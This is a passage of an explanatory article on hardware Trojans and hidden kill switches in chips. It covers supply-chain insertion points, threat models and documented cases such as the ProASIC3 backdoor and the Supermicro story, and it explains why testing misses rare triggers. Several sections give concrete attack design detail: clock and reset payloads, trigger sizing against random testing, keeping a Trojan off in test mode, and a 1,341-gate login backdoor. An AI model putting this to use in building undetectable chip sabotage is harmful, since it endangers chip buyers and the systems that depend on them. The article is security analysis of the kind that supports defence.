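# Hardware kill switches and hidden malicious chip functions: how far they can be detected in billion-transistor designs

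## How is a chip made, and where could a hidden function be added?

A hardware Trojan is a deliberate, hidden and harmful change to the circuitry of a computer chip. It might leak secrets, give an outsider control of the machine, or stop the chip from working. A kill switch is a function that disables a chip or the system around it, and a backdoor is a hidden way to access or control a chip. Both can also exist in software, and a kill switch doesn't have to be hidden, so each is a hardware Trojan only if it is hidden in the circuitry.

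Researchers have worked on the problem for about two decades, mainly because few companies still make a chip from start to finish. A typical chip company licenses parts of its design from other firms, processes the design with software it did not write, and sends the result to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips designed by others. The German Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) commissioned a study of these steps. *Threat from Hardware Trojans* (2024), a notice from the German science news service idw, reports that the study found an attacker could harm the product's safety or function at every step. BSI's own summary page, *Analysis of Hardware Manipulations in Distributed Manufacturing Processes*, says this is possible at almost all stages.

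Trojans are hard to find in large chips because a Trojan may need only a handful of transistors. Nvidia's Rubin, an AI processor, has 336 billion transistors, according to Mujtaba (2026) in *NVIDIA Rubin GPUs Bring 10x Increase in Agentic AI Performance Versus Blackwell*.

### Transistors, cells and the clock

A transistor is a tiny switch that a voltage turns on or off. A few transistors wired together make a logic gate, a circuit that outputs 0 or 1 depending on its inputs. An AND gate outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, an XOR gate outputs 1 when its two inputs differ, and an inverter turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. Engineers usually pick gates from a library of ready-made blocks called standard cells rather than drawing each transistor. Each cell contains a few transistors and performs one logic function, and most of a digital chip consists of long rows of these cells.

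A flip-flop is a memory cell that stores a single bit. It takes a new value only at a tick of the clock, a signal that alternates between 0 and 1 billions of times a second in fast chips. Between ticks, the gates compute the next set of values from the current one. Many flip-flops also have a reset input, which forces them to a fixed starting value when the chip powers up.

One of the larger test circuits in *Benchmarking of Hardware Trojans and Maliciously Affected Circuits* (Shakya, He and colleagues, 2017) is a network controller with 102,047 components. Assuming roughly ten transistors per component, the controller has about a million transistors, and Rubin has more than 300,000 times as many.

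### From written code to a drawing

A chip begins as a specification, a document that sets out what the chip should do. Designers turn this into RTL (register-transfer level), code in a language such as Verilog that describes what the chip does in each clock cycle. An employee can insert a Trojan at this stage by writing it into the code. Hicks, Finnicum and colleagues note in *Overcoming an Untrusted Computing Base* (2010) that designs run to millions of lines of code, while changing a single source file can be enough for a powerful attack.

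Designers also license finished blocks, such as a memory controller or a USB port, from outside suppliers. These blocks are called third-party IP (for "intellectual property"), and they can arrive as RTL, a list of connected cells, or finished layout. Shakya and colleagues point out that most suppliers deliver either finished layout or encrypted files, so the buyer often cannot read what it bought. Whoever combines the blocks could also add a hidden function. *CITADEL* (2026), which uses language models to write test Trojans, assumes that the integrating company alters the RTL and that the original designer and the foundry are honest.

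The next step is logic synthesis, in which a program translates the RTL into a netlist, the list of the chip's cells and the connections between them. The program needs full access to the design, so a corrupted version could add gates, though its makers would have to automate the attack for designs they have never seen. Sisejkovic, Reimann and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Security Guarantees for Trustworthy Hardware Supply Chains*, a study for Germany's cybersecurity agency, count even the text editor in which engineers write RTL as a possible point of attack. The cell library is a less obvious place to add a hidden function. *An Automated Framework for Generating Stealthy Cell-Embedded Hardware Trojans* (2026) describes a supplier who alters the inside of a cell but preserves its normal function and published characteristics. The change doesn't appear in the netlist, which lists the cells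 but not their internal structure.

Physical design turns the netlist into a layout, the geometric drawing of every layer of the chip, usually in the GDSII format. Software places each cell, routes the wires between cells, and builds the branching network that carries the clock to every flip-flop on time. Many companies hire an external design house for this, and some also hand over the RTL. The design house usually adds test circuitry, including scan chains, which string flip-flops together so that a tester can read and set the chip's internal state. These steps legitimately add wires and gates that the original designers did not write, which makes malicious additions easier to hide.

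### Masks, wafers, test and packaging

The layout then goes to the foundry as a file. According to Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, an attacker could alter it by intercepting the transfer, breaking into the foundry's submission portal or file storage, or working at the foundry with access to the intermediate files. One person is enough, and the rest of the foundry would manufacture the altered design without knowing about the change.

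The foundry, or a mask house working for it, uses the layout to make a set of masks, plates that each carry the pattern for one step in building the chip. Machines project the patterns onto a wafer, a thin disc of silicon with room for many chips. After each exposure, chemical and physical steps etch material away, deposit new material, or implant impurities ("dopants") that set how a transistor behaves. The transistors come first and the metal wiring goes on top. Any change to a mask appears in every chip made with it. The foundry can also change the dopants without altering the masks' visible shapes, or add circuitry in the empty patches that every layout has.

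No two chips are exactly alike, even neighbours on one wafer, because their transistors and wires differ slightly in dimensions and materials. Engineers call these natural differences process variation. They make it harder to check a suspect chip by comparing it with a golden chip, one known to be unaltered, because a small difference in power use or speed may come from a Trojan or from process variation. Shakya and colleagues warn that the large variation in advanced manufacturing can produce many false alarms and missed Trojans.

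Testers then check for manufacturing defects by feeding in patterns of bits and comparing the outputs with the expected ones, typically once on the wafer and again after packaging. *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the US standards agency NIST, treats testing as a stage that a chip company has to secure even though nobody inserts a Trojan there, because a dishonest tester could pass altered chips. The foundry or another firm cuts up the wafer and puts each chip in a package with pins or pads for the circuit board. Someone also loads the secret keys and settings that the chip needs.

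Sources disagree on whether anyone can still add a Trojan at this late point. Rekhi and colleagues say insertion is possible only before packaging. Sisejkovic and colleagues describe an assembly worker who puts an antenna or extra hardware into the package, or a device maker who swaps good chips for infected ones. *SenTrojan* (2026), on attacks against sensors, also includes maintenance staff who replace components or alter the traces on a board. The disagreement is mostly about what counts as the chip. Nobody at an assembly plant is going to rewire finished silicon in any quantity, but the buyer receives a package on a board, and the package can contain malicious hardware even if the silicon has not been altered.

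Sisejkovic and colleagues tried to rank the insertion points with two scores. Effort is E = κ/τ, where κ runs from 1 for RTL to 5 for a finished device and stands for the reverse engineering an attacker must do, and τ is 1 in a trusted workplace and 2 in an untrusted one. Impact is I = τ × δ, where δ is 2 if the attacker has direct access to the design and 1 otherwise. A selection of their results:

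| Who acts, and on what | Effort | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Chip company's employee, on the RTL | 1 | 2 |
| Supplier of third-party IP, through RTL used by the chip company | 1 | 1 |
| Cell library supplier, through the chip company's netlist | 2 | 1 |
| External design house's employee, on the RTL | 0.5 | 4 |
| Foundry employee, on the layout | 1.5 | 4 |
| Foundry employee, on the dopants of existing transistors | 2 | 4 |
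| Assembly worker, on the package | 2 | 2 |
| Device maker, by swapping chips | 2.5 | 2 |

They conclude that external design houses and foundries pose the greatest threat. That may well be right, but the conclusion follows largely from the formula, which gives a 4 to anyone who is untrusted and has direct access.

The NIST paper ranks severity by judgement. It gives a score of 10 when a malicious designer, integrator and manufacturer all work together, which falls to 8 without the manufacturer and to 6 without the designer. The reasoning is that designers know the circuit well enough to pick a very rare trigger, whereas a manufacturer has to add hardware that someone might notice. The claim about manufacturers looks doubtful, since Dorschel and colleagues make a working Trojan by swapping cells for others of the same size, without adding anything.

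### What counts as a hardware Trojan

Most Trojans have two parts. The trigger detects a condition and then activates the payload, which does the harm. The condition may be a particular input, a count of clock cycles, a temperature, or a radio signal. Some Trojans have no trigger and are active whenever the chip has power. Sisejkovic and colleagues also count malicious changes that remove or bypass logic as Trojans.

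Some writers use the term more broadly. Rekhi and colleagues include Trojans in circuit boards and in firmware, the low-level software that runs a device. Firmware is best treated separately for detection, because a manufacturer can usually replace it with an update, which can't be done with transistors. An update can also add a kill switch years after an inspector has photographed every layer of the silicon and found it clean, because the malicious code can use the chip's legitimate power and reset controls. Boot code that the factory fixes permanently in the silicon is an intermediate case, since it is software but can't be changed without changing the layout.

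Accidental flaws can do just as much damage as deliberate ones. Intel's Pentium processor of the 1990s gave wrong answers to certain divisions, and Hicks and colleagues put the cost of recalling five million chips at 500 million dollars. They also observe that bugs are so common in complex systems that malice is difficult to prove. A well-made Trojan could therefore pass for a mistake even after it was found. Shakya and colleagues add that engineers can model defects statistically and design tests around them, but have no such model of intention.

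Makers disclose some disabling functions. Many processors shut themselves down when they overheat, and many have a debug port through which an engineer can halt them. These are not considered Trojans, because the buyer can read about them in the manual. A documented shutdown circuit with one undocumented input would be a Trojan, so examining the circuit without knowing what the buyer was told will not always show whether it is one.

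### Payloads that disable, and payloads that spy

Stopping the clock is perhaps the simplest way to disable a chip. An AND gate on the main clock line can do this, with the clock at one input and a control signal at the other. The control signal is normally 1, and the clock passes through. When the trigger drives the control signal to 0, the gate's output stays at 0, the flip-flops it feeds stop taking new values, and the circuit freezes. Designers already put gates like this on clock lines to save power, so an attacker may only have to connect a wire to one of them. Changing the clock's speed can also disable a chip. Shakya and colleagues describe a Trojan that alters the clock circuit's settings in an FPGA, a chip whose logic the customer configures after purchase. If the clock ticks too fast, flip-flops store the gates' outputs before the gates have finished computing them.

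Holding the chip in reset works in much the same way. One gate on the reset line keeps the reset signal active, which holds the flip-flops it reaches at their starting values. With either a frozen clock or a stuck reset, switching the power off and on may clear the trigger and revive the chip. The effect lasts only if the trigger condition returns at once or a stored bit, such as a blown fuse, survives the power cut.

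Other disabling payloads target a particular function. Sisejkovic and colleagues describe a change to a processor's decoder, the part that interprets each instruction, that makes the processor stop executing anything after a chosen sequence of instructions. The attacker must know the instruction set, find the decoder, and ideally know what the processor is for, such as controlling a radar. They also outline a hypothetical conspiracy against an aircraft. An insider reveals which chip the aircraft will use, the design house adds a payload that blocks instructions, the assembly plant hides an antenna in the package, and an employee of the aircraft manufacturer installs the part. The plan is elaborate, and each additional person involved could reveal it.

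Corrupting results is subtler, because the chip keeps running. An XOR gate placed in a signal's path passes the signal unchanged while its second input is 0 and inverts it when that input is 1. Someone who doesn't understand the design can insert the gate on a random wire, as Sisejkovic and colleagues note, but without knowing what will go wrong or whether it will matter.

A chip can also be made to wear out early. In electromigration, a steady current through a thin wire slowly pushes metal atoms along until the wire breaks, and a Trojan can make this worse. One of the test circuits from Shakya and colleagues has power lines that are too narrow in one region. In an FPGA, a Trojan could turn an input pin into an output, so that two chips drive the same wire to opposite voltages and the resulting current destroys hardware. Slow wear needs no trigger and resembles ordinary ageing, but the attacker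 can't control when the chip fails. SoS-VO's *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips*, a digest of work at Ruhr University Bochum, describes an attacker shutting down parts of a telecommunications network at the touch of a button. Slow wear is poorly suited to that attack, because every infected chip would need a trigger that the attacker can reach.

A payload that leaks secrets must do more than a kill switch. It has to tap the right data, such as an encryption key, and send it out through a debug port, an ordinary output, or small fluctuations in power use or timing, and someone has to be there to collect it. It also has to stay unnoticed while it works, perhaps for years, whereas a kill switch has to work only once and needs to stay hidden only until then.

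Payloads that grant access can be small too, since they may only need to flip the bit that separates ordinary programs from privileged ones. Hicks and colleagues call the result a foothold. Malicious software uses it to carry out the attack, and the foothold remains after that software is removed. Dorschel and colleagues built one into Ibex, a small open-source processor. An attacker with this control over a machine can usually also turn it off, so a backdoor often also works as a kill switch.

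Researchers have often studied payloads that disable a chip. Of the roughly 90 infected test circuits that Shakya and colleagues had published by 2017, 34 deny service when active, 35 change the chip's function, 24 leak information and 3 degrade performance, with some counted twice. Academics chose which Trojans to build, so these numbers may not reflect what attackers would choose.

### Two threat models

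Any claim that a method detects Trojans depends on a threat model, which is an assumption about who is dishonest and what they can do. Shakya and colleagues consider three parties: the supplier of third-party IP, the company that develops the chip, and the foundry. Each can be trusted or untrusted, which gives seven combinations, excluding the one where all three are trusted. For detection, the main distinction is between an untrusted design and a trusted design made by an untrusted foundry.

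When the design is untrusted, the Trojan is already in the files sent to the foundry. Hicks and colleagues use this model. They consider rogue employees and tainted third-party IP, and assume that the attackers are few and cannot corrupt the separate team that does the final checks. An honest foundry will reproduce the Trojan in every chip, so comparing the chips with each other or with the layout won't reveal it. The only independent reference is the specification, which seldom lists everything the chip must never do.

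When the design is trusted but the foundry is not, the finished layout is assumed to be clean and an attacker changes it afterwards. Defenders can therefore use the layout as a reference and check that the chip matches it. Dorschel and colleagues use this model but assume the attacker can only replace one standard cell with another from the same library, because they think no practical defence exists against an unrestricted foundry. Detection rates measured under this assumption apply only to attackers who make this kind of change.

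Someone who buys a finished chip on the open market is in a worse position than either model describes. Shakya and colleagues describe this buyer's case, in which the IP supplier, the developer and the foundry are all untrusted. The buyer normally has no RTL, netlist or layout, and cannot know whether any chip on sale is golden.

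## Has a hidden kill switch or backdoor ever been found in a real chip?

Researchers have found a backdoor in the ProASIC3, an American FPGA, but nobody has shown that anyone put it there to do harm. The chip's maker described the hidden function as a factory test feature. As of December 2026, nobody had publicly confirmed a malicious hardware Trojan in the silicon of any commercial chip, including the H20, an AI chip that China questioned Nvidia about in 2025. The other well-known stories either lack physical evidence or concern a circuit board rather than a chip.

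### How the worry became public

The Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the Pentagon, warned in *High Performance Microchip Supply* (2005) that adversaries could slip unauthorised circuits into military chips and use them to disrupt weapons at critical times, or shorten a chip's life with small changes to the manufacturing process. It based this warning on the opportunity for such attacks, which it called "enormous and increasing". It reported that the US military's share of chip purchases had fallen from about 7 percent in the 1970s to 1 or 2 percent by the early 2000s, too little to influence the industry, and that most advanced foundries were outside the United States.

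The report's best-known claim is that neither electrical testing nor reverse engineering can reliably detect an altered chip. The support for this is thin, because it rests on reasonable expert guesses rather than measurements. The report cites a briefing by Randy Goodall of the industry consortium SEMATECH in a footnote, and its appendix on verification consists of one slide from that briefing. Goodall thought that testing a chip through its signals was "probably" as hard as the travelling salesman problem, a route-planning puzzle for which nobody knows a fast general solution. Imaging a chip without destroying it would have to resolve individual transistors through the package and the upper layers.

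According to Defense Industry Daily, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, launched a three-year programme called Trust in Integrated Circuits in late 2007 and later followed it with another, IRIS. Adee (2008) described the first round in *The Hunt for the Kill Switch*, an article for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. DARPA sent three contractors four identical versions of a chip that contained malicious circuitry, without saying what it was, and gave them a few months to find as much of it as they could. Adee wrote that the Pentagon was nervous because a single F-35 fighter contained, by various estimates, from several hundred to more than a thousand chips, and nobody could easily trace all of them to their source.

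The article made the phrase "kill switch" popular, mostly through the two stories it opened with.

### A radar in Syria and a switch in France

In September 2007 Israeli jets bombed a suspected nuclear site in north-eastern Syria, and a supposedly state-of-the-art Syrian radar gave no warning. Adee reported speculation by bloggers that someone had built a backdoor into the radar's off-the-shelf processors and had switched them off with a coded signal.

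The story gained authority as others repeated it. *The New York Times* reported it in 2009, in an article that Nrbelex quoted in *Trojan Kill Switches In Military Technology*, a post on the technology forum Slashdot. The newspaper said the first accounts of the raid had credited sophisticated jamming, but IEEE Spectrum had since cited "a European industry source" on a possible built-in kill switch. An unnamed American semiconductor executive also claimed direct knowledge. However, Adee's Spectrum article had attributed the Syrian story to bloggers and mentioned a European chip maker in a separate story about French equipment, so the newspaper may have combined the two. Markoff (2010), in *Not the First Cyberweapon*, called the alleged device a software kill switch, which would not be a hardware Trojan.

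Nobody has published an analysis of a chip from the radar. More than ten years after the raid, researchers at University College London still called the story a rumour in *A witch-hunt for trojans in our chips* (Bentham's Gaze, 2018). Jamming would explain the radar's failure just as well, and it needs no access to Syria's suppliers.

The French story has a single source, an American defence contractor who spoke to Adee anonymously. The contractor said that a European chip maker had recently built a remotely accessible kill switch into its processors, and that French defence firms had used these processors in military equipment so that France could disable it if it fell into hostile hands. IEEE Spectrum could not confirm this. If the story is true, the French firms knew about the switch, and it would have been hidden only from whoever captured or later acquired the equipment.

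Neither story names a chip or a manufacturer, so no company has had anything specific to deny.

### The backdoor in the ProASIC3

The ProASIC3 case is much better documented. In *Breakthrough silicon scanning discovers backdoor in military chip*, Skorobogatov and Woods (2012) examined this FPGA, which the American company Actel had sold since 2005. Microsemi had bought Actel by the time they published. The chip stores a customer's design as configuration bits, 1,913,600 of them in the model they tested. Actel advertised that nobody could read these bits back "via JTAG or any other method". JTAG is a standard test port, a few pins through which engineers send numbered commands to a chip and move data in and out.

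They started with Actel's design software, which produces programming files that list many of the chip's commands in readable form. Then they built a board to try the remaining commands and measure the length of the data register each one connected to. An unused command connects to a one-bit register, so a longer register indicated a working function that Actel had not documented. They found many such functions, recorded the chip's power use while it ran them, and identified one that required a 128-bit key and had the same strong protection against power measurements as the customer's own passkey.

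Ordinary equipment could not extract the key. A correct guess was detectable only once 32 consecutive bits were right, and each attempt took about 15 seconds of averaging to separate the signal from the noise. Trying all 2³² combinations would have taken about 2,000 years. Skorobogatov and Woods instead used their own technique, pipeline emission analysis. Its hardware compares each power signal with the previous one in real time and measures a band of only 20 kHz, whereas an oscilloscope would capture 200 MHz and far more noise. This produced the key in about a day, and the whole search took two weeks.

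With the key, the researchers could rewrite protected memory and read out the configuration, which Actel had said was unreadable. They wrote that an attacker could also destroy the chip by loading a configuration that draws too much current, and that the same key unlocked every ProASIC3 chip and three related product families. Nobody can fix chips already in use, because the function is in the silicon.

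An early draft leaked in May 2012, and the news coverage blamed China. In *Latest news on my Hardware Security Research*, Skorobogatov says that he and Woods never made that accusation. But the same web page includes a letter to governments that describes an American military chip "manufactured in China" and asks for more funding. Woods worked for Quo Vadis Labs, which owns the patented technique. This background helps explain the tone of the coverage but doesn't affect the technical result.

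Robert Graham, a security researcher, argued against a malicious explanation in Errata Security's *Bogus story* (2012). Graham suspected that Actel had bought its JTAG block from a supplier. Such blocks contain debugging functions, and a maker may lock the dangerous ones with a key because removing them means paying for new masks. Graham thought it very unlikely that a factory had added something so complex, though it might have been able to reactivate an existing function by flipping a single bit. One reader commented that a spy agency would have hidden its work better and made it look like an accident.

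Microsemi denied that there was a problem. In a statement reprinted by the security writer Bruce Schneier (2012) in *Backdoor Found (Maybe) in Chinese-Made Military Silicon Chips*, the company said that it disables the internal test facility in all shipped chips and that only a customer's passcode can open it. New Electronics' *Microsemi reacts to ProASIC3 FPGA backdoor claim* adds that the company could not verify the finding because the researchers had not been in contact. Skorobogatov and Woods answered that the passcode protects the test facility only if the customer also sets a special fuse, which Actel did not tell customers about. They could also extract the passcode.

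Graham criticised Microsemi as well as the researchers. In a follow-up post (Errata Security, 2012), he pointed out that the company had ignored the central fact that two outsiders had read back data it had called unreadable. He guessed that the chip had several levels of protection and that many customers used a lower one without realising it, which would explain why Microsemi denied having the backdoor that the researchers had found.

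The two sides later met, and Skorobogatov reports that Microsemi confirmed the function to be the factory test interface, which settles most of the dispute. Skorobogatov and Woods had argued that the backdoor was deliberate because Actel's design software contains files that refer to it. They were right that somebody had designed it, but companies also design test interfaces deliberately. The ProASIC3 had a real backdoor in its silicon that could have served as a kill switch. It is not a confirmed hardware Trojan, because there is no evidence that anyone intended it for an attack.

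They found the backdoor through commands on a standard port, JTAG, and clues in the manufacturer's own software. A Trojan that a foundry adds to someone else's design would leave no clues in the designer's software and needn't respond to JTAG at all, so the same approach might not detect it.

### Spy chips on server boards

The most famous case concerns extra chips allegedly added to server motherboards from Supermicro, a Californian company, rather than altered silicon. *The Big Hack*, published by Bloomberg Businessweek in October 2018, claimed that Chinese spies had reached almost 30 American companies, including Amazon and Apple, through their hardware suppliers. The spies had hidden the tiny chips on the boards during manufacture in China, according to Meyer's summary of the claims in *China's Military Reportedly Snuck Spy Chips Onto Hardware Used by U.S. Warships* (2018). Bloomberg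 said 17 sources had confirmed the story, according to Tech Monitor (2018).

The companies' denials were unusually specific. AWS's *Setting the Record Straight on Bloomberg BusinessWeek's Erroneous Article* states that Amazon had never found modified hardware or malicious chips in Supermicro boards in any of its systems, and had not taken part in any government investigation. Supermicro said it had never found such a chip and no customer had reported one. Apple suggested that the reporters had confused the story with a 2016 incident in which it found an infected software driver on one Supermicro server in a laboratory. Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, described a search of emails and of data centre, financial and shipment records, according to Data Center Knowledge's *Apple, AWS CEOs Say Bloomberg Should Retract the Spy Chip Story*. An outside audit of old and new Supermicro boards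 also found nothing, according to iMore's *Did China hardware-hack Supermicro servers used by Apple and Amazon?* (2018).

The denials alone don't settle the matter, because a company that had found spy chips in its servers might well prefer to keep quiet. The lack of a physical specimen is stronger evidence against the story. Schneier (2018), in *That Bloomberg Supply-Chain-Hack Story*, noted that American and British government agencies had also denied the story, and argued that if anyone had put malicious chips on motherboards in large numbers, somebody would have published a photograph by then. Bloomberg still stood by its reporting at the time, but no such board has become public in the eight years since.

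Schneier's argument is strong for circuit boards, because the owner of a server can open it and see an extra component. It is much weaker for chips, because a Trojan made of a few altered transistors would not show up in a photograph of the board, and few owners have the equipment to photograph the transistors.

### What the lack of a confirmed case shows

Malicious Trojans in silicon may be very rare, or they may go undetected. To judge how strongly the lack of public cases suggests that they are rare, suppose that attackers have altered N chip designs and that each alteration has a chance q of becoming public. If the cases are independent, the chance that none has become public is (1 − q)^N.

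The chance of hearing about no Trojans depends heavily on q, the probability that any given one becomes public. For that to happen, someone has to examine the chip, the method has to detect the change, the examiner has to recognise it as malicious, and someone who knows about it has to disclose it. If each step had a 1 in 5 chance of happening once the earlier ones had, q would be 1 in 625. With 100 altered designs in the world, there would then be an 85 percent chance of hearing about none. If q were 1 in 20, that chance would fall below 1 percent. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows the real ones.

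Several things suggest that q is low. Few buyers ever open a chip. The ProASIC3 dispute showed how hard it is to prove why a function is there, even after finding it and extracting its key. Governments may also keep their discoveries secret. The Defense Science Board advised the Pentagon to keep its detection abilities "highly protected", because an adversary who understood them could design around them. Announcing a find would reveal part of those abilities. A well-hidden kill switch also gives no sign of its presence until someone uses it.

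There are also good reasons to think N is small. Graham estimated that changing a chip's design costs millions of dollars, though he later accepted that altering a single metal layer costs less. Malicious firmware costs far less, and an attacker can often install it remotely, aim it at one victim and erase it afterwards, whereas an altered mask leaves evidence in every chip made with it. Schneier likewise thought there were easier and less obvious ways to add backdoors to networking equipment than planting chips. A foundry often cannot tell where a chip will end up, and the Defense Science Board itself thought buying commercial parts anonymously carried less risk.

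A country that supplies complex weapons may not need a kill switch. Kellerman, in *This Chip will Self-Destruct*, says that the F-35 does not have one, but quotes a former American defence official on how the United States controls the maintenance, software updates and intelligence data that the aircraft depends on. The United States can openly withhold these from an ally without altering any chips.

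Rarity seems the better explanation for ordinary commercial chips, where most attackers could do just as well by compromising firmware. It is a weaker explanation for a few valuable targets, such as military systems whose owners inspect and replace the software. Attackers have a reason to pay for malicious hardware that survives a clean installation of that software, and owners who find it have a reason to keep quiet.

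Blind tests are one way to get evidence that could separate the two explanations. In these tests, inspectors search for planted Trojans without knowing how many there are or where they are. The Defense Science Board proposed a yearly contest like this to estimate how well defences work, and DARPA's test chips followed the same idea. Published results would show what share of Trojans a method catches, at least for Trojans like the planted ones.

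Inspectors could then apply the method to chips bought at random and publish every result, including the clean ones. If they examine n designs with a method that catches a share s of Trojans and find none, they can say with 95 percent confidence that no more than about 3/(n × s) of all designs contain one. For 300 designs, that limit is about 1 percent if the method catches 90 percent of Trojans, and 10 percent if it catches only 10 percent. Random sampling would still miss an attack aimed at one buyer, and Skorobogatov and Woods warn that taking chips apart fails when only a small fraction of them contain the Trojan.

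Evidence could also come from the attackers' side, through leaked documents, defectors or criminal trials. Such evidence could expose a kill switch without anyone having to find a few transistors, though investigators would still want to see the chip. Investigators might also discover a kill switch after its use, if many machines with the same part failed at once and someone recovered the parts for examination. The Syrian radar might have provided such an opportunity, but no investigator has reported opening its chips.

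## Why can testing miss a hidden function among billions of transistors?

Manufacturers test chips for defects before selling them, not for hidden functions. A Trojan with a trigger does nothing unusual until its condition occurs, and a tester who doesn't know the condition can only set it off by chance. A trigger needs only a few dozen gates for random tests to take centuries to set it off. In small circuits, more targeted tests catch most Trojans that researchers place at random, but far fewer when an attacker chooses the location.

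### What a production test checks

Test engineers start from a model of manufacturing defects. The most common model is the stuck-at fault, in which a wire stays at 0 or 1 regardless of what the gates before it compute. For each wire in the netlist, a program finds a pattern of input bits that would produce a wrong output if that wire were stuck. To check that an AND gate's output isn't stuck at 0, for example, the pattern has to set both inputs to 1 and set the later gates so that an error would reach a pin or flip-flop that the tester can read. The tester loads the pattern through the scan chains, runs the chip for a clock cycle or so, and compares the result with the expected one.

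One test pattern can check many wires, so these tests are short. In *DETERRENT* (2022), Gohil, Patnaik and colleagues ran a commercial test tool on a small processor with 23,511 gates, and it produced 796 patterns.

Engineers judge a test by its fault coverage, the share of the modelled faults that it detects. If a foundry adds a Trojan to the layout, the new wires aren't in the designers' netlist, so a test can reach 100 percent fault coverage without checking any of them. If the Trojan was in the netlist from the start, the test-generation program creates patterns for its wires as it does for the rest of the design, and the chip passes if the foundry has built the Trojan correctly.

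The patterns also leave almost all of a chip's behaviour untested. In *Designing and implementing malicious hardware*, King, Tucek and colleagues (2008) considered a modest processor with sixteen 32-bit registers and two memories of 16 and 64 kilobytes. Together these hold 655,872 bits, so the processor has at least 2^655,872 possible states. They thought testing might well miss a malicious circuit even if the attacker took no precautions against detection.

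### How long a trigger can stay hidden

*Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection* (2026), a study of automated detectors, lists rare values, delays and rare input sequences as the typical trigger conditions. Some triggers are analog and build up electric charge instead of using logic gates, but most research on testing concerns digital ones.

A rare-value trigger compares some of the chip's wires with a fixed pattern of bits and activates the payload when they all match. If the trigger checks k wires and the tester applies random bits, each test has a 1 in 2^k chance of matching. The tester therefore needs 2^k tests on average, and the chance that N tests all miss is (1 − 2^−k)^N, or about e^(−N/2^k). At one billion tests per second, this gives:

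| Bits in the trigger value | Average time to hit it | Chance of hitting it within an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.00007 seconds | almost certain |
| 32 | 4.3 seconds | almost certain |
| 40 | 18 minutes | 96 percent |
| 48 | 3.3 days | 1.3 percent |
| 64 | 585 years | 1 in 5 million |

An hour of random testing at that speed would rule out short trigger values fairly well, but an attacker needs very little extra circuitry to use a longer one. Comparing k wires with a fixed value takes k − 1 two-input AND gates, plus an inverter for each bit that has to be 0. Going from 32 bits to 64 therefore adds 32 AND gates and about 16 inverters, and raises the average time to hit the trigger from 4 seconds to 585 years.

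One billion tests per second is also an optimistic rate. Scan chains pass bits one at a time, so filling a chain of 1,000 flip-flops takes 1,000 ticks of the test clock. At 100 million ticks per second, a tester can load 100,000 patterns per second and would take about 12 hours to hit a 32-bit value.

The attacker can save gates by building the trigger from signals that are already rare. An eight-input AND gate outputs 1 for only one random pattern in 256. Combining four such outputs takes three two-input AND gates, and if the four signals are independent, the trigger fires once in 256⁴ patterns. This is as rare as a random match with a specific 32-bit value. Using eight outputs and seven two-input gates makes the trigger as rare as a match with a specific 64-bit value.

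Sequence triggers require several events in order. How hard they are to find with random tests depends on whether a wrong event resets the sequence. Suppose a trigger needs two particular 32-bit values. If the second must immediately follow the first, random tests need about 2^64 attempts, the same as for a single 64-bit value. If the trigger records the first value's arrival and waits indefinitely for the second, they need only 2 × 2^32 attempts on average, which takes less than 9 seconds at a billion tests per second.

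A counter can delay the payload without any input from the attacker. At a billion ticks per second, a 56-bit counter takes 2.3 years to fill, and no factory test runs that long. However, the attacker can't choose which machines fail, and an ordinary counter resets when the power goes off. A calendar-based trigger needs a source for the date, such as timestamps in the data the chip processes, which makes it easier to find than a counter. If the payload activates on any date after a certain day, a tester can run the system with its clock set decades ahead. This won't work if the trigger requires one exact second.

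An attacker could also connect the trigger to the signal that puts the chip into test mode. One extra gate would then keep the Trojan off whenever a tester uses the scan chains, even if the test patterns meet its trigger condition.

### A login backdoor in 1,341 gates

In an early demonstration, King and colleagues built malicious versions of Leon3, an open-source processor, and ran them with Linux on an FPGA board. The original processor had 1,787,958 logic gates and a design of 11,195 lines. Their login backdoor added 1,341 gates, about 0.08 percent, and 117 lines.

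The trigger is a sequence of bytes that the attacker sends to the machine in an unsolicited network packet. The operating system will discard the packet, but first it has to read the contents to verify a checksum. While the processor does this, the extra circuitry detects the sequence. It copies the rest of the packet into a reserved part of the cache, the processor's small fast memory, and runs it as a program hidden from other software.

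The hidden program monitors login attempts. When someone enters the password "letmein", it changes the result of the password check so that the attacker can log in to any account, including the administrator's. It then unloads itself and frees its cache space. The malicious hardware needs few gates because it only has to load and run a hidden program. The attacker supplies that program later and can replace it, for example with one that shuts the machine down.

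The design avoids most of the signs that a tester might notice. The processor ran at its normal speed of 40 MHz. Benchmark programs took 1.34 percent longer when an intruder used the backdoor to steal a password file during the run, and 1.32 percent longer when an intruder stole the same file by logging in with the real password. Leaving the hidden program active all the time would be much easier to notice, because it slowed the benchmarks by 13 percent.

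King and colleagues wrote that a trigger waiting for a specific input will "almost certainly pass testing". They also pointed out that the attacker must later deliver that input to the machine. If the machine is a server on the internet, the attacker can easily do this with a network packet. A chip in an isolated system is much harder to reach, so the attacker may have to rely on a counter or on data that the system will process anyway.

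Their backdoor was added in the processor's source code, so it didn't have to fit into a finished layout. They expected the same circuitry to be an even smaller share of larger processors. At roughly ten transistors per gate, it would make up about one in every 25 million transistors on Nvidia's Rubin.

### Tests aimed at rare signals

Random tests are wasteful because they mostly repeat common situations inside the chip. A tester can do better by guessing that the attacker built the trigger from rare signals, meaning wires that almost always carry the same value. The tester doesn't know which of these wires the trigger uses, but can choose test patterns that push many of them to their rare values.

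Chakraborty, Wolff and colleagues (2009) introduced a method of this kind in *MERO*. The method simulates a Trojan-free netlist with 100,000 random patterns and lists every wire that takes one of its two values at most 20 percent of the time. It then takes the patterns that produce the most rare values, flips their bits one by one, and keeps each flip that produces more. It stops when every wire on the list has taken its rare value at least N times, usually 1,000.

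This works because repeated visits to each rare value raise the chance that several will coincide. If a trigger needs q independent signals with probabilities p₁ to p_q, the expected number of times it fires is

S = c × N × p₂ × p₃ × … × p_q

where c is at least 1 and depends on the patterns. For four signals that are rare 20 percent of the time, with N = 1,000 and c = 1, S is 1,000 × 0.2³ = 8, so the trigger should fire several times. For eight such signals S is about 0.013, and the trigger will probably never fire. Four signals with a probability of 1 percent each are worse still for the tester, with S = 0.001.

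Chakraborty and colleagues tried the method on eight standard test circuits, the largest with 6,500 wires and other connection points. They sampled up to 100,000 random Trojans per circuit and compared three sets of patterns. The averages were:

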